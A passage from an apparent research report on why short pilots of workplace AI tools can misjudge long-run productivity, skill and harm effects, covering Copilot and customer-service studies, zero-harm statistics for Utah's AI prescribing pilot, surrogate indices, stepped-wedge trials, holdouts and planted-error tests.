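| Working in Word | 1.6 | No clear change | No clear change |

The average time saved on email lasted even as some people stopped using Copilot. If everyone had benefited equally, it should have shrunk by about a third. This suggests that the people who stopped had been saving little time, or that those who continued learned to save more. A fall in use is therefore a poor measure of how much benefit has been lost.

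The estimates for regular users may be too high. Dillon and colleagues define regular users as people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, and attribute the whole effect of access to them. Access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, so they divide the average saving of 1.3 hours by 0.36 to get 3.6 hours. If occasional users also saved some time, regular users saved less than that. An increase in "concentration time" also doesn't necessarily mean that people concentrated more. The term refers to blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email, so people who spend less time on email will tend to have more of it.

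Meetings did not get shorter, although people used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change how they handle email on their own, but need others to agree to shorten a meeting. For the median participant, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. Results were not clearly different for the half of participants with more Copilot users among their close colleagues, but even in that half the average share was only 37%. The trial may therefore understate the benefits of firm-wide adoption, though this is only a plausible guess, because nobody in the trial worked in a firm where everyone had Copilot.

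A pilot in a single firm could also have given a very different estimate of use. People with access to Copilot used it in 6% of weeks at the firm that used it least and 75% at the firm that used it most. The trial is strong evidence that some changes in habits last six months, but weak evidence about productivity, because it did not measure the quality of anyone's work.

### Do customer service agents keep their gains?

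*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady, so an estimate from the first few weeks would have been slightly low.

The assistant sometimes went down without warning. During these outages, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, and a pilot that measured performance only while the assistant was running would have missed this benefit. The outages are moderate evidence against deskilling among these agents. But the company did not choose at random who got the assistant first,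 and brief outages can't show what happens to skills after years of use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. This difference matters for the long-run effect because newcomers gain experience over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new agent without AI resolves two issues an hour and improves steadily to 2.6 after eight months. With AI, she reaches 2.6 after two months and stays there. The assistant's effect is 21% at two months (2.6 compared with 2.15) but zero by eight months, because the agents without it have caught up, not because the tool has become worse or she has lost interest in it. A company that constantly replaces its staff would keep much of the benefit. One whose agents stay for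 ten years would keep very little, so a pilot with new recruits would greatly overstate its long-run gain.

Alibaba's experiment has this weakness too, because all its agents were fairly new. Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the total length of a chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after about 38% of chats.

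Repeat contacts affect the workload more than the shorter chats do. If every chat has a 38% chance of leading to another of the same length, each problem takes an average of 1/(1 − 0.38), or 1.61, chats. Reducing that chance to 36% would lower the average to 1.56 and save about 3% of total chat time, nearly three times as much as the assistant saved. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings would overestimate the assistant's benefit.

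The average also doesn't show that the best agents did worse with the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* reports that the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the experiment received lower ratings when they used it, and more of their customers had to ask again. Agents handle several chats at once, and these agents spent longer away from each chat when they used the AI. If Alibaba's veterans work more like its best new agents than its average new agents, the pilot overstated the benefit of giving everybody the assistant.

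Use rose during the four weeks, unlike in the Copilot trial. The increase came from suggestions that agents sent unchanged, while the share they edited first stayed about the same. That could reflect better judgement or less checking, and the experiment ended too soon to show whether the trend continued.

### Why stable results across studies don't mean stable benefits

The evidence on software teams is weaker. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 people in three teams at a consulting firm that introduced a coding assistant and an internal chatbot. One team's completed *story points*, the units software teams use to estimate the work in a task, rose 59.1%, from 281 to 447.

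The data span 13 months but include only 16 to 21 weeks after adoption for each team. There was no control group, so easier projects or more urgent deadlines could also explain the increase. Teams set their own story points, and they may have started giving more points to the same work. The amount of code they wrote hardly changed. Tomaz and colleagues take this to mean that each line was worth more, but it is also consistent with teams inflating their story points.

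The same team planned 1,155 points of work, up from 447, so the share it finished fell from 63% to 39%. The paper reports significance tests for planned and unfinished points, but not for completed ones. The study gives little reason to expect the 59% gain in completed points to last or to occur elsewhere.

The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues draws on much more data. Across 16 estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, the average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. When the researchers added the studies one at a time in order of publication, from 2022 to 2025, the average settled at about the same figure. This doesn't show that the benefit of AI lasts for years, because a study's publication date doesn't indicate how long its participants had used AI.

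But each study tested different people, often only for a short time. Suppose programmers gain 5% in their first week with AI and 20% after a year. If every study tests people in their first week, the results will be 5% in both 2022 and 2025, even though each user's gain quadruples within a year. Conversely, better models could raise the results from one year to the next even if every user's benefit faded after a few months.

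A running average also responds slowly to new results. If 12 studies average 0.33 and the next four average 0.60, the overall average rises only to (12 × 0.33 + 4 × 0.60)/16, or 0.40. A shift from laboratory experiments to studies of open-source projects could hide an improvement completely, because the laboratory experiments found much larger gains than the open-source studies, which averaged 0.01.

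Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to find out how the benefit changes as they keep using AI. Even that may not be enough if the tools change between measurements, as they did for the ten developers who returned for METR's second experiment. The meta-analysis is moderate evidence that AI helps programmers on average, but it doesn't show whether a short pilot would overstate or understate a user's later gain.

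### The J-curve

Using a new technology well often means changing how a company works, which takes time and money before it brings any benefit. Productivity may therefore fall at first and rise later. Economists call this pattern a *J-curve*, after its shape on a graph.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a week. After it installs an AI system, output drops to 90 for a year while staff retrain and rearrange the production line, and then rises to 106. The factory loses 520 units in the first year and then gains six a week, so it takes another 87 weeks to make up the loss, until about two years and eight months after installation. A six-month pilot would have shown only the 10% drop in output.

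*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys that covered AI use in 2017 and 2021. The technology predated today's chatbots and included machine vision and software for tasks such as quality control and sales forecasting. About 23% of plants used some form of AI in 2021.

Plants that used more AI that year were less productive than otherwise similar plants. A one-standard-deviation increase in the paper's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower *total factor productivity*, which compares a plant's output with all the labour, equipment and materials it uses. A separate analysis followed firms from 2012 to 2017 and found a loss of about 2%.

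The paper also estimates a far larger loss of 44%, using a method meant to correct for firms choosing whether to adopt AI. The method uses managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding their plant back, and assumes that this expertise affects productivity only through AI use. The result applies to plants that would not have adopted AI without the expertise, about 3% of the sample. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. This large revision is a reason to treat the 44% with caution, but all three methods found an early loss.

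Firms that already used AI in 2017 grew faster on average over the next four years. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while overall manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, productivity per worker grew by about 2% more for each standard deviation increase in AI use.

These later gains are less certain than they look. They were measured only in firms that survived until 2021, so any that failed because of a costly AI project are missing. Some firms may also have turned to AI during a bad year, in which case part of their later growth would be an ordinary recovery. McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the losses usually last.

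The plants' records show signs of reorganisation. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and, in the short term, cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old also dropped some management routines, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary workers.

McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' productivity loss to these abandoned routines, by comparing a loss of 32% with the total loss of 68%. Because successive percentage losses multiply, it is better to compare their logarithms, which gives a share of about 35% (0.40/1.13). On either estimate, a company might avoid some of the early loss by keeping routines that still work.

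A pilot that involves reorganising a whole factory may end during the dip and greatly understate the long-run gains. A pilot in one team that keeps its old routines may show neither the dip nor the later gains. Its results would then overstate performance in the first year of full adoption and understate it in later years. The evidence for a J-curve is moderate for factories but weak for office chatbots, which people can start using without reorganising production.

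Comparing plants within one firm may also mislead. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were 40% more productive per worker if their firm used it elsewhere. This estimate comes from a similar method to the 44% loss, so its size is doubtful. But if AI in one plant helps the others, a company that uses another of its plants as a control will underestimate the benefit.

### Staffing, junior jobs and pay

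A pilot can show that an assistant lets agents handle 14% more chats, but not what the company will do with the extra capacity. The company could handle the same number of chats with about 88% of its agents. That is three fewer people in a team of 25, whom a manager is unlikely to dismiss during a pilot, but over 1,200 fewer in a company with 10,000 agents. The company might cut jobs, stop hiring beginners or offer customers faster service. The remaining agents' pay will also depend on what other employers do.

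In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such effects across Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots were likely to matter, including software development, office work and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

Chatbot users already earned more than similar non-users before ChatGPT came out. Since then, the two groups' earnings and hours have changed by about the same amount, and the study rules out an average effect of more than 2%. Total working hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces.

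The result for pay is less conclusive than it sounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saving at only 3%. If employers had passed half of that on to workers, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which the 2026 estimates can't rule out. Stronger evidence is that earnings also didn't change among people who believed they were saving over an hour a day. They may have overestimated the time they saved, but a company that expects time saved in a pilot to affect its wage bill within two years is probably too optimistic.

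The 2025 version claimed more precision, ruling out effects above 1%. The 2026 update gives more detail on what changed instead of pay. Among chatbot users, 85% spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% where the employer did not promote them. Some of the new work was checking the AI's output.

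AI also created work for some people who didn't use it. About 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it. A pilot that measured only the time saved by teachers who used a chatbot would leave out this extra work and overstate the benefit.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen more than those of non-users, by about 4% of a full-time job. Chatbots may have helped them move, or people may find a chatbot more useful when they are new to a job. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster among users who switched than among other Danish workers. These users were too few to raise the average for all users, and they may have switched because the new job paid better.

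AI's effect on junior jobs is harder to assess. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In Denmark, the share of early-career workers in the occupations studied fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

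The Danish estimates are consistent with an extra fall of at most about a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. They make up 43% of all workplaces, so their adoption of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of the decline (0.43 × 0.33). This is good evidence that employers who adopted chatbots had not cut many junior jobs as a result by the end of 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard's study is weaker evidence about AI's effect on the whole labour market. If employers hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, employers without chatbots may cut back as much as those with them, and comparing the two groups would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard think such wider effects were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. But their sample consisted of people employed in these occupations, so it could not include graduates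 whom nobody had hired. The records also end two years ago, before today's more capable AI agents.

McElheran and colleagues tracked firms for four years, but not their workers. Among these workplace studies, only Humlum and Vestergaard's follows the same workers for more than a year after chatbots arrived. It records their pay, hours and occupations, but not how well they do their work, so none of the studies measures the same people's performance after more than a year with AI.

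## Can early measurements predict late outcomes?

Few organisations can wait years for data before choosing a tool, so most have to infer its later effects from what the pilot recorded. This is hardest when a harm is rare or slow to appear.

### What can a pilot without any harm rule out?

Suppose a pilot treats n patients and none of them comes to harm. If each patient has the same independent risk p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

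(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no complications. It works well for more than about 30 patients. To rule out an injury rate of one in 2,000, a pilot would need about 6,000 patients and no injuries.

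Few pilots are that large. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photos of their face, and the AI recommends a topical treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that for the first 100 patients, doctors approve the AI's choice before it goes to a pharmacy. Doctors then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and they check less after the 500th patient according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, or after roughly another 500 patients according to KSL.

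If no patients are harmed, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A 500-patient pilot with no harm is therefore still consistent with a service that harms 60 in every 10,000 patients.

Even these limits may be too favourable to the AI. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, so their results show how safe the AI and the doctor are together. Only the next 400 patients get prescriptions that no doctor has approved first, and if none of them is harmed, the limit is 0.75%. Even for those 400, a doctor who spots a mistake a day later may stop the treatment before it does harm.

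The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, but the risk rises if people check the AI's work less carefully over time. Suppose the AI would harm 2% of patients if nobody checked its work, and doctors prevent 90% of those harms. The actual rate is then 0.2%, and a pilot with 500 patients has a 37% chance of recording no harm. If doctors later prevent only 60%, the rate rises to 0.8%, which is above the limit the pilot seemed to establish. In Utah, the plan includes reducing the checks. The risk could also fall if the company uses what it learns from the early patients to correct the AI's faults.

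Another assumption is that somebody notices every harm. Nolla's patients answer weekly check-ins, and the company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and any outcomes it has observed. If only half of all harms were noticed, a pilot with no reported harm among 500 patients would put the upper limit on the harm rate at 3/(0.5 × 500), or 1.2%. Outside auditors could help, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share patients' data with state-vetted auditors without identifying the patients.

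Some statisticians think an upper limit is the wrong thing to report. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends combining the result with everything already known about the risk. Suppose the earlier evidence is equivalent to a study of 400 patients in which two were harmed. After 100 more patients without harm, the best estimate is 2/500, or 0.4%. A regulator who used the 3% upper limit in a cost-benefit calculation would expect 300 harmed patients per 10,000 instead of 40, and might reject a useful service.

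This approach depends on the quality of the earlier evidence. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can show how often the AI chooses the treatment a doctor would choose, but not how patients react to the treatment or whether they use it properly.

### Harms that take time to appear

Even a very large pilot will miss a harm that has not had time to occur. If 100,000 patients go six months without harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the risk of harm, but only for harm within those six months.

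Patients who join late make the problem worse. Suppose 500 people join the Utah pilot at a steady rate over its 12 months. If a harm takes nine months to show, only the 125 who joined in the first three months will have been in the pilot long enough by the end. The limit for that harm is 3/125, or 2.4%, instead of 0.6%. For a harm that takes more than a year to show, the pilot sets no limit.

Researchers who can't wait for a late outcome often predict it from an early measurement, called a *surrogate*. Cancer trials use tumour size to predict survival, and in MASAI the number of cancers found at screening was a surrogate for the number of interval cancers counted two years later.

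A change's effect on a surrogate can have the opposite sign from its long-run effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook gave randomly chosen users a version with fewer safeguards against low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, seeing about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active.

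### The surrogate index

Combining several early measurements may give a better prediction than any one of them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with two datasets. One comes from a trial that records the early measurements and who got the treatment, but ends too soon to record the late outcome. The other comes from past records, which include the early measurements and the late outcome, but not the treatment.

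Let S be the early measurements, X people's characteristics before the trial, and Y the late outcome. The analyst uses the past records to work out the average late outcome for each combination of early measurements and characteristics:

index(s, x) = average of Y when S = s and X = x

The analyst then calculates this index for everyone in the trial. The predicted long-run effect is the average index in the group with the treatment minus the average in the control group. In the simplest case, with a linear relationship and two early measurements, this becomes

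predicted effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ show how strongly each early measurement predicts the late outcome in the past records.

Suppose a hospital group wants to know how an AI that marks suspicious spots on scans will affect the share of abnormalities its departments find in three years' time (the numbers are invented). In old records, departments that found one percentage point more in a given quarter found 0.6 points more three years later. Departments whose doctors worked one hour less overtime a week found 0.2 points more. In a three-month randomised pilot, the AI raises detection by five points and cuts overtime by two hours. The predicted long-run gain is

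0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 points

The prediction is correct only if the comparison within the trial is fair and two further assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* means the early measurements capture everything about the treatment that affects the late outcome. If two departments have the same detection rate, overtime and background, knowing which one had the AI should not help predict how they will do in three years. *Comparability* means the early measurements predict the late outcome in the trial as they did in the past records, so 0.6 and 0.2 must still be the right numbers. Researchers can't test either assumption with the trial and the past records, because no department in them has both a known treatment and a known late outcome.

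Surrogacy can fail even if the AI affects the late outcome only through detection and overtime. Well-trained doctors find more abnormalities both now and in three years, so part of the 0.6 reflects their training, which the AI doesn't improve. If the effect of early detection itself is only 0.4, the true gain is 2.4 points instead of 3.4. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden common causes of this kind lead to overestimates, and may even produce a rise in short-term engagement alongside a fall in long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such cases.

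### How well has the index predicted known results?

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients that began in the 1980s. In Riverside County, people were randomly assigned, 4,405 to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work each quarter by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this known result aside and tried to predict it from the early data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites as the past data.

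| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Predicted nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, a forecast that held the early effect constant would have overstated the nine-year effect by more than 80%. The index was off by only 0.3 points. Some of that accuracy came from the first six quarters, which are a sixth of the nine years. But the index also did well on the last 30 quarters, with an implied prediction of about 5.0 points compared with an actual effect of about 5.3.

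With only one quarter of data, the index's prediction would have been far too pessimistic. Six quarters were enough, but nobody could have known that in the 1980s.

The full data also let the researchers test the assumptions. With six quarters of early data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability did fail. People in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with similar backgrounds and early records. This had little effect on the estimate, probably because a difference that affects participants and the control group equally cancels out when the two are compared. Without assuming comparability, the data would have been consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points. Without assuming surrogacy, the range would have been −18.6 to +12.4 points.

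The largest test comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, studied 200 experiments on the company's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 test groups. They used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days. The prediction and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

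That figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so someone who always predicted "no effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which make up 22% of it.

Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days. The index would have approved 65% of all the changes with such a benefit, and none that proved significantly harmful. Its errors would therefore mostly have made Netflix too cautious. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, which is easy if each takes two weeks instead of nine. A hospital choosing a single diagnostic system can't make up for a mistake by running more experiments.

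*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix adopted a new early measure after checking it on 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the ones it planned to run. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covered a longer period and found that an index based on more than a month of data gave about the same estimates as customers' actual revenue over 18 months.

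Results from social programmes are less consistent. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the method to nine long trials in developing countries and found that it underestimated positive long-run effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. They suggest this was partly because the early data left out some of the ways the programmes helped.

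There is good evidence that the index can guide decisions about small changes to a product that a company has tested many times. The evidence for social programmes is moderate. None of this evidence comes from people using an AI tool at work.

### Why AI at work is a hard case

An index can't account for an effect that doesn't show up in the early measurements. Loss of unaided skill is the clearest example, because assisted performance can stay high while it happens. In the scan example, suppose that three years from now the AI is unavailable for 20% of scans, and doctors' detection rate on those scans is 10 percentage points lower because they are out of practice. This lowers overall detection by two points, so the true gain is 1.4 points instead of 3.4.

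Early data that omit skill can also miss a benefit, such as what the customer support agents learned from their AI assistant. Predictions based on such data will be too high if people lose skill and too low if they gain it.

AI can also change what an early measurement means. In records from before AI, a support agent who answers quickly probably knows the product well. With an AI assistant, a newcomer can answer just as quickly by sending its suggestions without reading them. The old records may show that fast agents make fewer mistakes a year later, but the newcomer's speed is not evidence of the knowledge that made those agents reliable.

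Past data from one kind of tool may not predict the late outcomes of another. Data on older drug alerts, for instance, might be little help in predicting the effects of an AI that writes a doctor's notes. Experts in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same type as those it was learned from. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to how a site ranks content. The experts also thought that assuming that the long-run effect will equal the short-run one, which is often hard to improve on, may work poorly for new products and radical changes.

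The effects of two programmes with the same goal can change differently over time. Riverside's job programme pushed people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more emphasis on training. According to *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, Riverside's strong early effects tended to shrink over nine years, while the weaker early effects in Alameda and Los Angeles did not. A company choosing between an AI that answers its staff's questions and one that teaches them might likewise pick the wrong one if it looked only at early output.

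Unlike a training course, a permanent AI tool stays in use after the pilot and keeps affecting its users, so early measurements can't capture its whole effect without extra assumptions. Past records may also include later help that a new tool's users won't get. If departments with good early results used to receive more staff, the index would include the extra staff's achievements in the predicted benefit of good early results. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that such follow-on investments make the predicted effect of a new treatment too large.

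### Which early measurements would work better?

Pilots often measure speed and satisfaction because both are easy to record. According to the National Law Review, Utah's earlier pilot of AI-issued prescription renewals requires the company to report patient satisfaction, how long a renewal takes, and details of doctors' reviews. Speed and satisfaction are worth knowing, but neither shows whether the AI renewed a drug that a patient should have stopped taking.

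Better surrogates measure something on the path to the late outcome.

| Late outcome | Weak early measurement | Better early measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from AI errors | Number of corrections staff make | Share of known AI errors that staff catch, week by week |
| Performance when the AI is unavailable | Speed with the AI | Accuracy without the AI on a sample of cases |
| Total workload | Time per chat or document | Total time, including repeat contacts and corrections |
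| Continued use | Satisfaction in the first week | Use in the last weeks of the pilot |

At Alibaba, for instance, repeat contacts gave a less flattering picture of the assistant than chat times and ratings did.

Mistakes that reviewers find can also help estimate the risk of rare injuries, because the mistakes are more common than the injuries. Suppose Utah's doctors would have changed eight (2%) of the 400 prescriptions that they reviewed after the AI issued them. If one in 20 such mistakes injures a patient, the expected injury rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a pilot with 500 patients would have a 61% chance of recording no injuries, but the eight mistakes would still show that patients were at risk. The estimate depends on knowing how often a mistake leads to injury, and it leaves out mistakes that the doctors miss.

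A measurement may stop predicting the outcome once people try to improve the measurement itself. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, activity that day will rise, but people will be no more likely to stay. Similarly, a supplier judged on how many errors staff catch could make the AI's test errors easier to spot. Using several measurements makes it harder to raise the scores without improving the outcome, and Athey and colleagues give the same reason for using more than one test to judge a school programme.

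These measurements are better choices in principle, but nobody has shown how well they predict the late effects of AI at work. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched known long-run results. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimating an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long-run experiments as the index has measurements. An index estimated this way from all four measurements in the table would need at least four long trials of similar AI tools.

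## Which study designs would reveal harms that emerge later?

Some harms don't appear in a pilot's early data, so an organisation can find them only if it keeps measuring after the tool has spread. Several study designs can do this, but each misses some kinds of late harm, so they work best in combination.

### Holdouts

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group that goes without the tool after everyone else has received it. Comparing this group with the rest a year or two later measures the tool's effect in routine use, after any novelty has worn off. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests a day and keep some users out of all of them to measure the changes' combined longer-term effect. Collis used Facebook's holdout as a nine-year experiment on advertising, because people can take a long time to adjust their behaviour.

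A holdout can be fairly small. If a company with 1,000 workers withholds the tool from 100 of them instead of 500, the standard error of the estimated effect is only 1.67 times as large (√(0.25/0.09)), and 400 more workers get the tool. But 100 people are too few to reveal a rare harm.

A holdout also doesn't show why an effect changed. If everyone else started using the AI on the same day, their length of use and the calendar date advance together. When AI users make more mistakes after a year, they may have become careless or an update may have made the AI worse, and the comparison with the holdout looks the same either way.

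### Rollout in random order

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every group starts without the tool, then the groups switch to it at different times, in random order, until all have it. Manz and colleagues used this design to test prompts for cancer doctors. It suits a hospital that can't train all its wards at once, or that thinks permanently denying anyone the tool would be unethical. Because the wards start at different times, researchers can compare one ward's tenth month of use with another's first during the same calendar month.

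The usual analysis wastes this advantage by assuming that the tool has its full effect immediately and keeps it. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what happens when the effect actually changes with exposure time. If the wards switch in Q equal groups and δ(s) is the true effect after s periods of use, the standard estimate is on average

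w(1)·δ(1) + w(2)·δ(2) + … + w(Q)·δ(Q)

with the weights

w(s) = 6(s − Q − 1)·[(1 + 2φQ)s − (1 + φ + φQ)Q] / [Q(Q + 1)(φQ² + 2Q − φQ − 2)]

Here φ is the share of the variation in wards' average results that comes from lasting differences between wards. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative, and the last weight is always negative when φ is above zero. The table applies the formula to four groups of wards with φ = 0.5, using invented effects in percentage points of detection.

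| Periods of use | Weight | Tool that becomes harmful | Tool that slowly becomes useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −2 | +2 |
| 4 | −0.15 | −4 | +3 |
| True average | | −1 | +1.5 |
| Standard estimate | | +2.5 | −0.25 |

The harmful tool appears to raise detection by 2.5 points, more than it ever did. The useful one appears slightly harmful. This happens because the analysis partly compares wards that have just received the tool with those that have had it longest. If long use has worsened detection in the early wards, the newer ones look good by comparison.

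A φ of 0.5 is realistic. Kenny and colleagues calculate that φ is 0.72 with 50 patients per ward in each period, even if lasting differences between wards account for only 5% of the variation between patients. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows that a similar problem affects trials that introduce several interventions, as a hospital might with two AI tools.

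The remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each exposure time, which makes each estimate less precise. This works only if the effect depends on exposure time rather than the calendar date. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, found that analysing by the wrong one of the two can also give an estimate with the wrong sign. The standard analysis works fairly well when the effect depends on the date. Lee and colleagues assume that the effect varies with only one of the two, but an AI tool's effect may vary with both, since users change with exposure and suppliers release updates on particular dates. Once every ward has the tool, date-related changes in its effect can no longer be estimated, which is a good reason to add a holdout.

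### Google's method

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people learn to ignore adverts on its search page. Clicks in an ordinary test depend both on the adverts people see now and on habits they formed earlier. The effect of habit is usually much smaller, so a seasonal change in the effect of the current adverts can easily hide it.

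Google's solution was to show one group a changed version of the page, typically for about three months, while another group saw the usual version. Both groups then saw the same version, so any remaining difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before.

The drawback is that no result arrives until the end, so Google also showed the changed version each day to a new random sample of people who normally saw the usual one. On day 60, for example, two groups were seeing the changed version, one with 60 days' experience of it and the other with almost none. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) used a similar design in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*.

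*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more likely to ignore adverts after seeing irrelevant ones or landing on poor pages, and more likely to click after good experiences. Their willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, so a short test would overstate the benefit of showing more adverts and understate the benefit of showing better ones. Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search page by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

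This is strong evidence that the method can detect slow changes in habits, although it comes from Google's own staff. Predicting such changes is harder. Hohnhold and colleagues could model the effects of advert quality but found changes to the page's design much harder to understand, and a new AI tool is probably more like a design change.

A hospital could use the same idea to test whether nurses stop responding to an AI alert, by comparing nurses who have had the alert for a year with nurses who have just received it. Both groups would use the same version in the same week. If start dates were assigned at random, and the first group responds to 50% of correct alerts while the second responds to 65%, a year's exposure has cut the response rate by 15 percentage points. The comparison leaves out nurses who have quit, so it would understate the decline if those most tired of the alert were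 also the most likely to leave.

### Withdrawal tests

A *withdrawal test* measures what people can still do unaided during a planned period without the tool. The colonoscopy study in Norway by Pedersen and colleagues included one, following endoscopists after their AI was removed, but it had no control group. Testing a holdout group at the same time, on the same cases, would provide that control.

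One day without the AI tool is too short a test, because people may do badly just from the surprise of losing it. A longer period also helps distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, since effort should recover sooner than skill.

The test can also understate the loss of skill. People may try harder when they know it is a test, and each test gives them practice. Staff who work unaided for one week every few months may keep skills that they would lose in a hospital that never switches the AI off. That may be a good reason to continue the tests after the study. The main drawback is that work slows down and patients lose the AI's help for a week.

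### Planted errors

A withdrawal test can't show whether people check the AI's output while they use it. The most direct way to measure this is to plant errors in the output and count how many of the errors people catch.

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, where the software added a planted item to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more planted items also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them, so the tests measured a relevant skill. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones, so planted errors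 can make people look more careful than they are.

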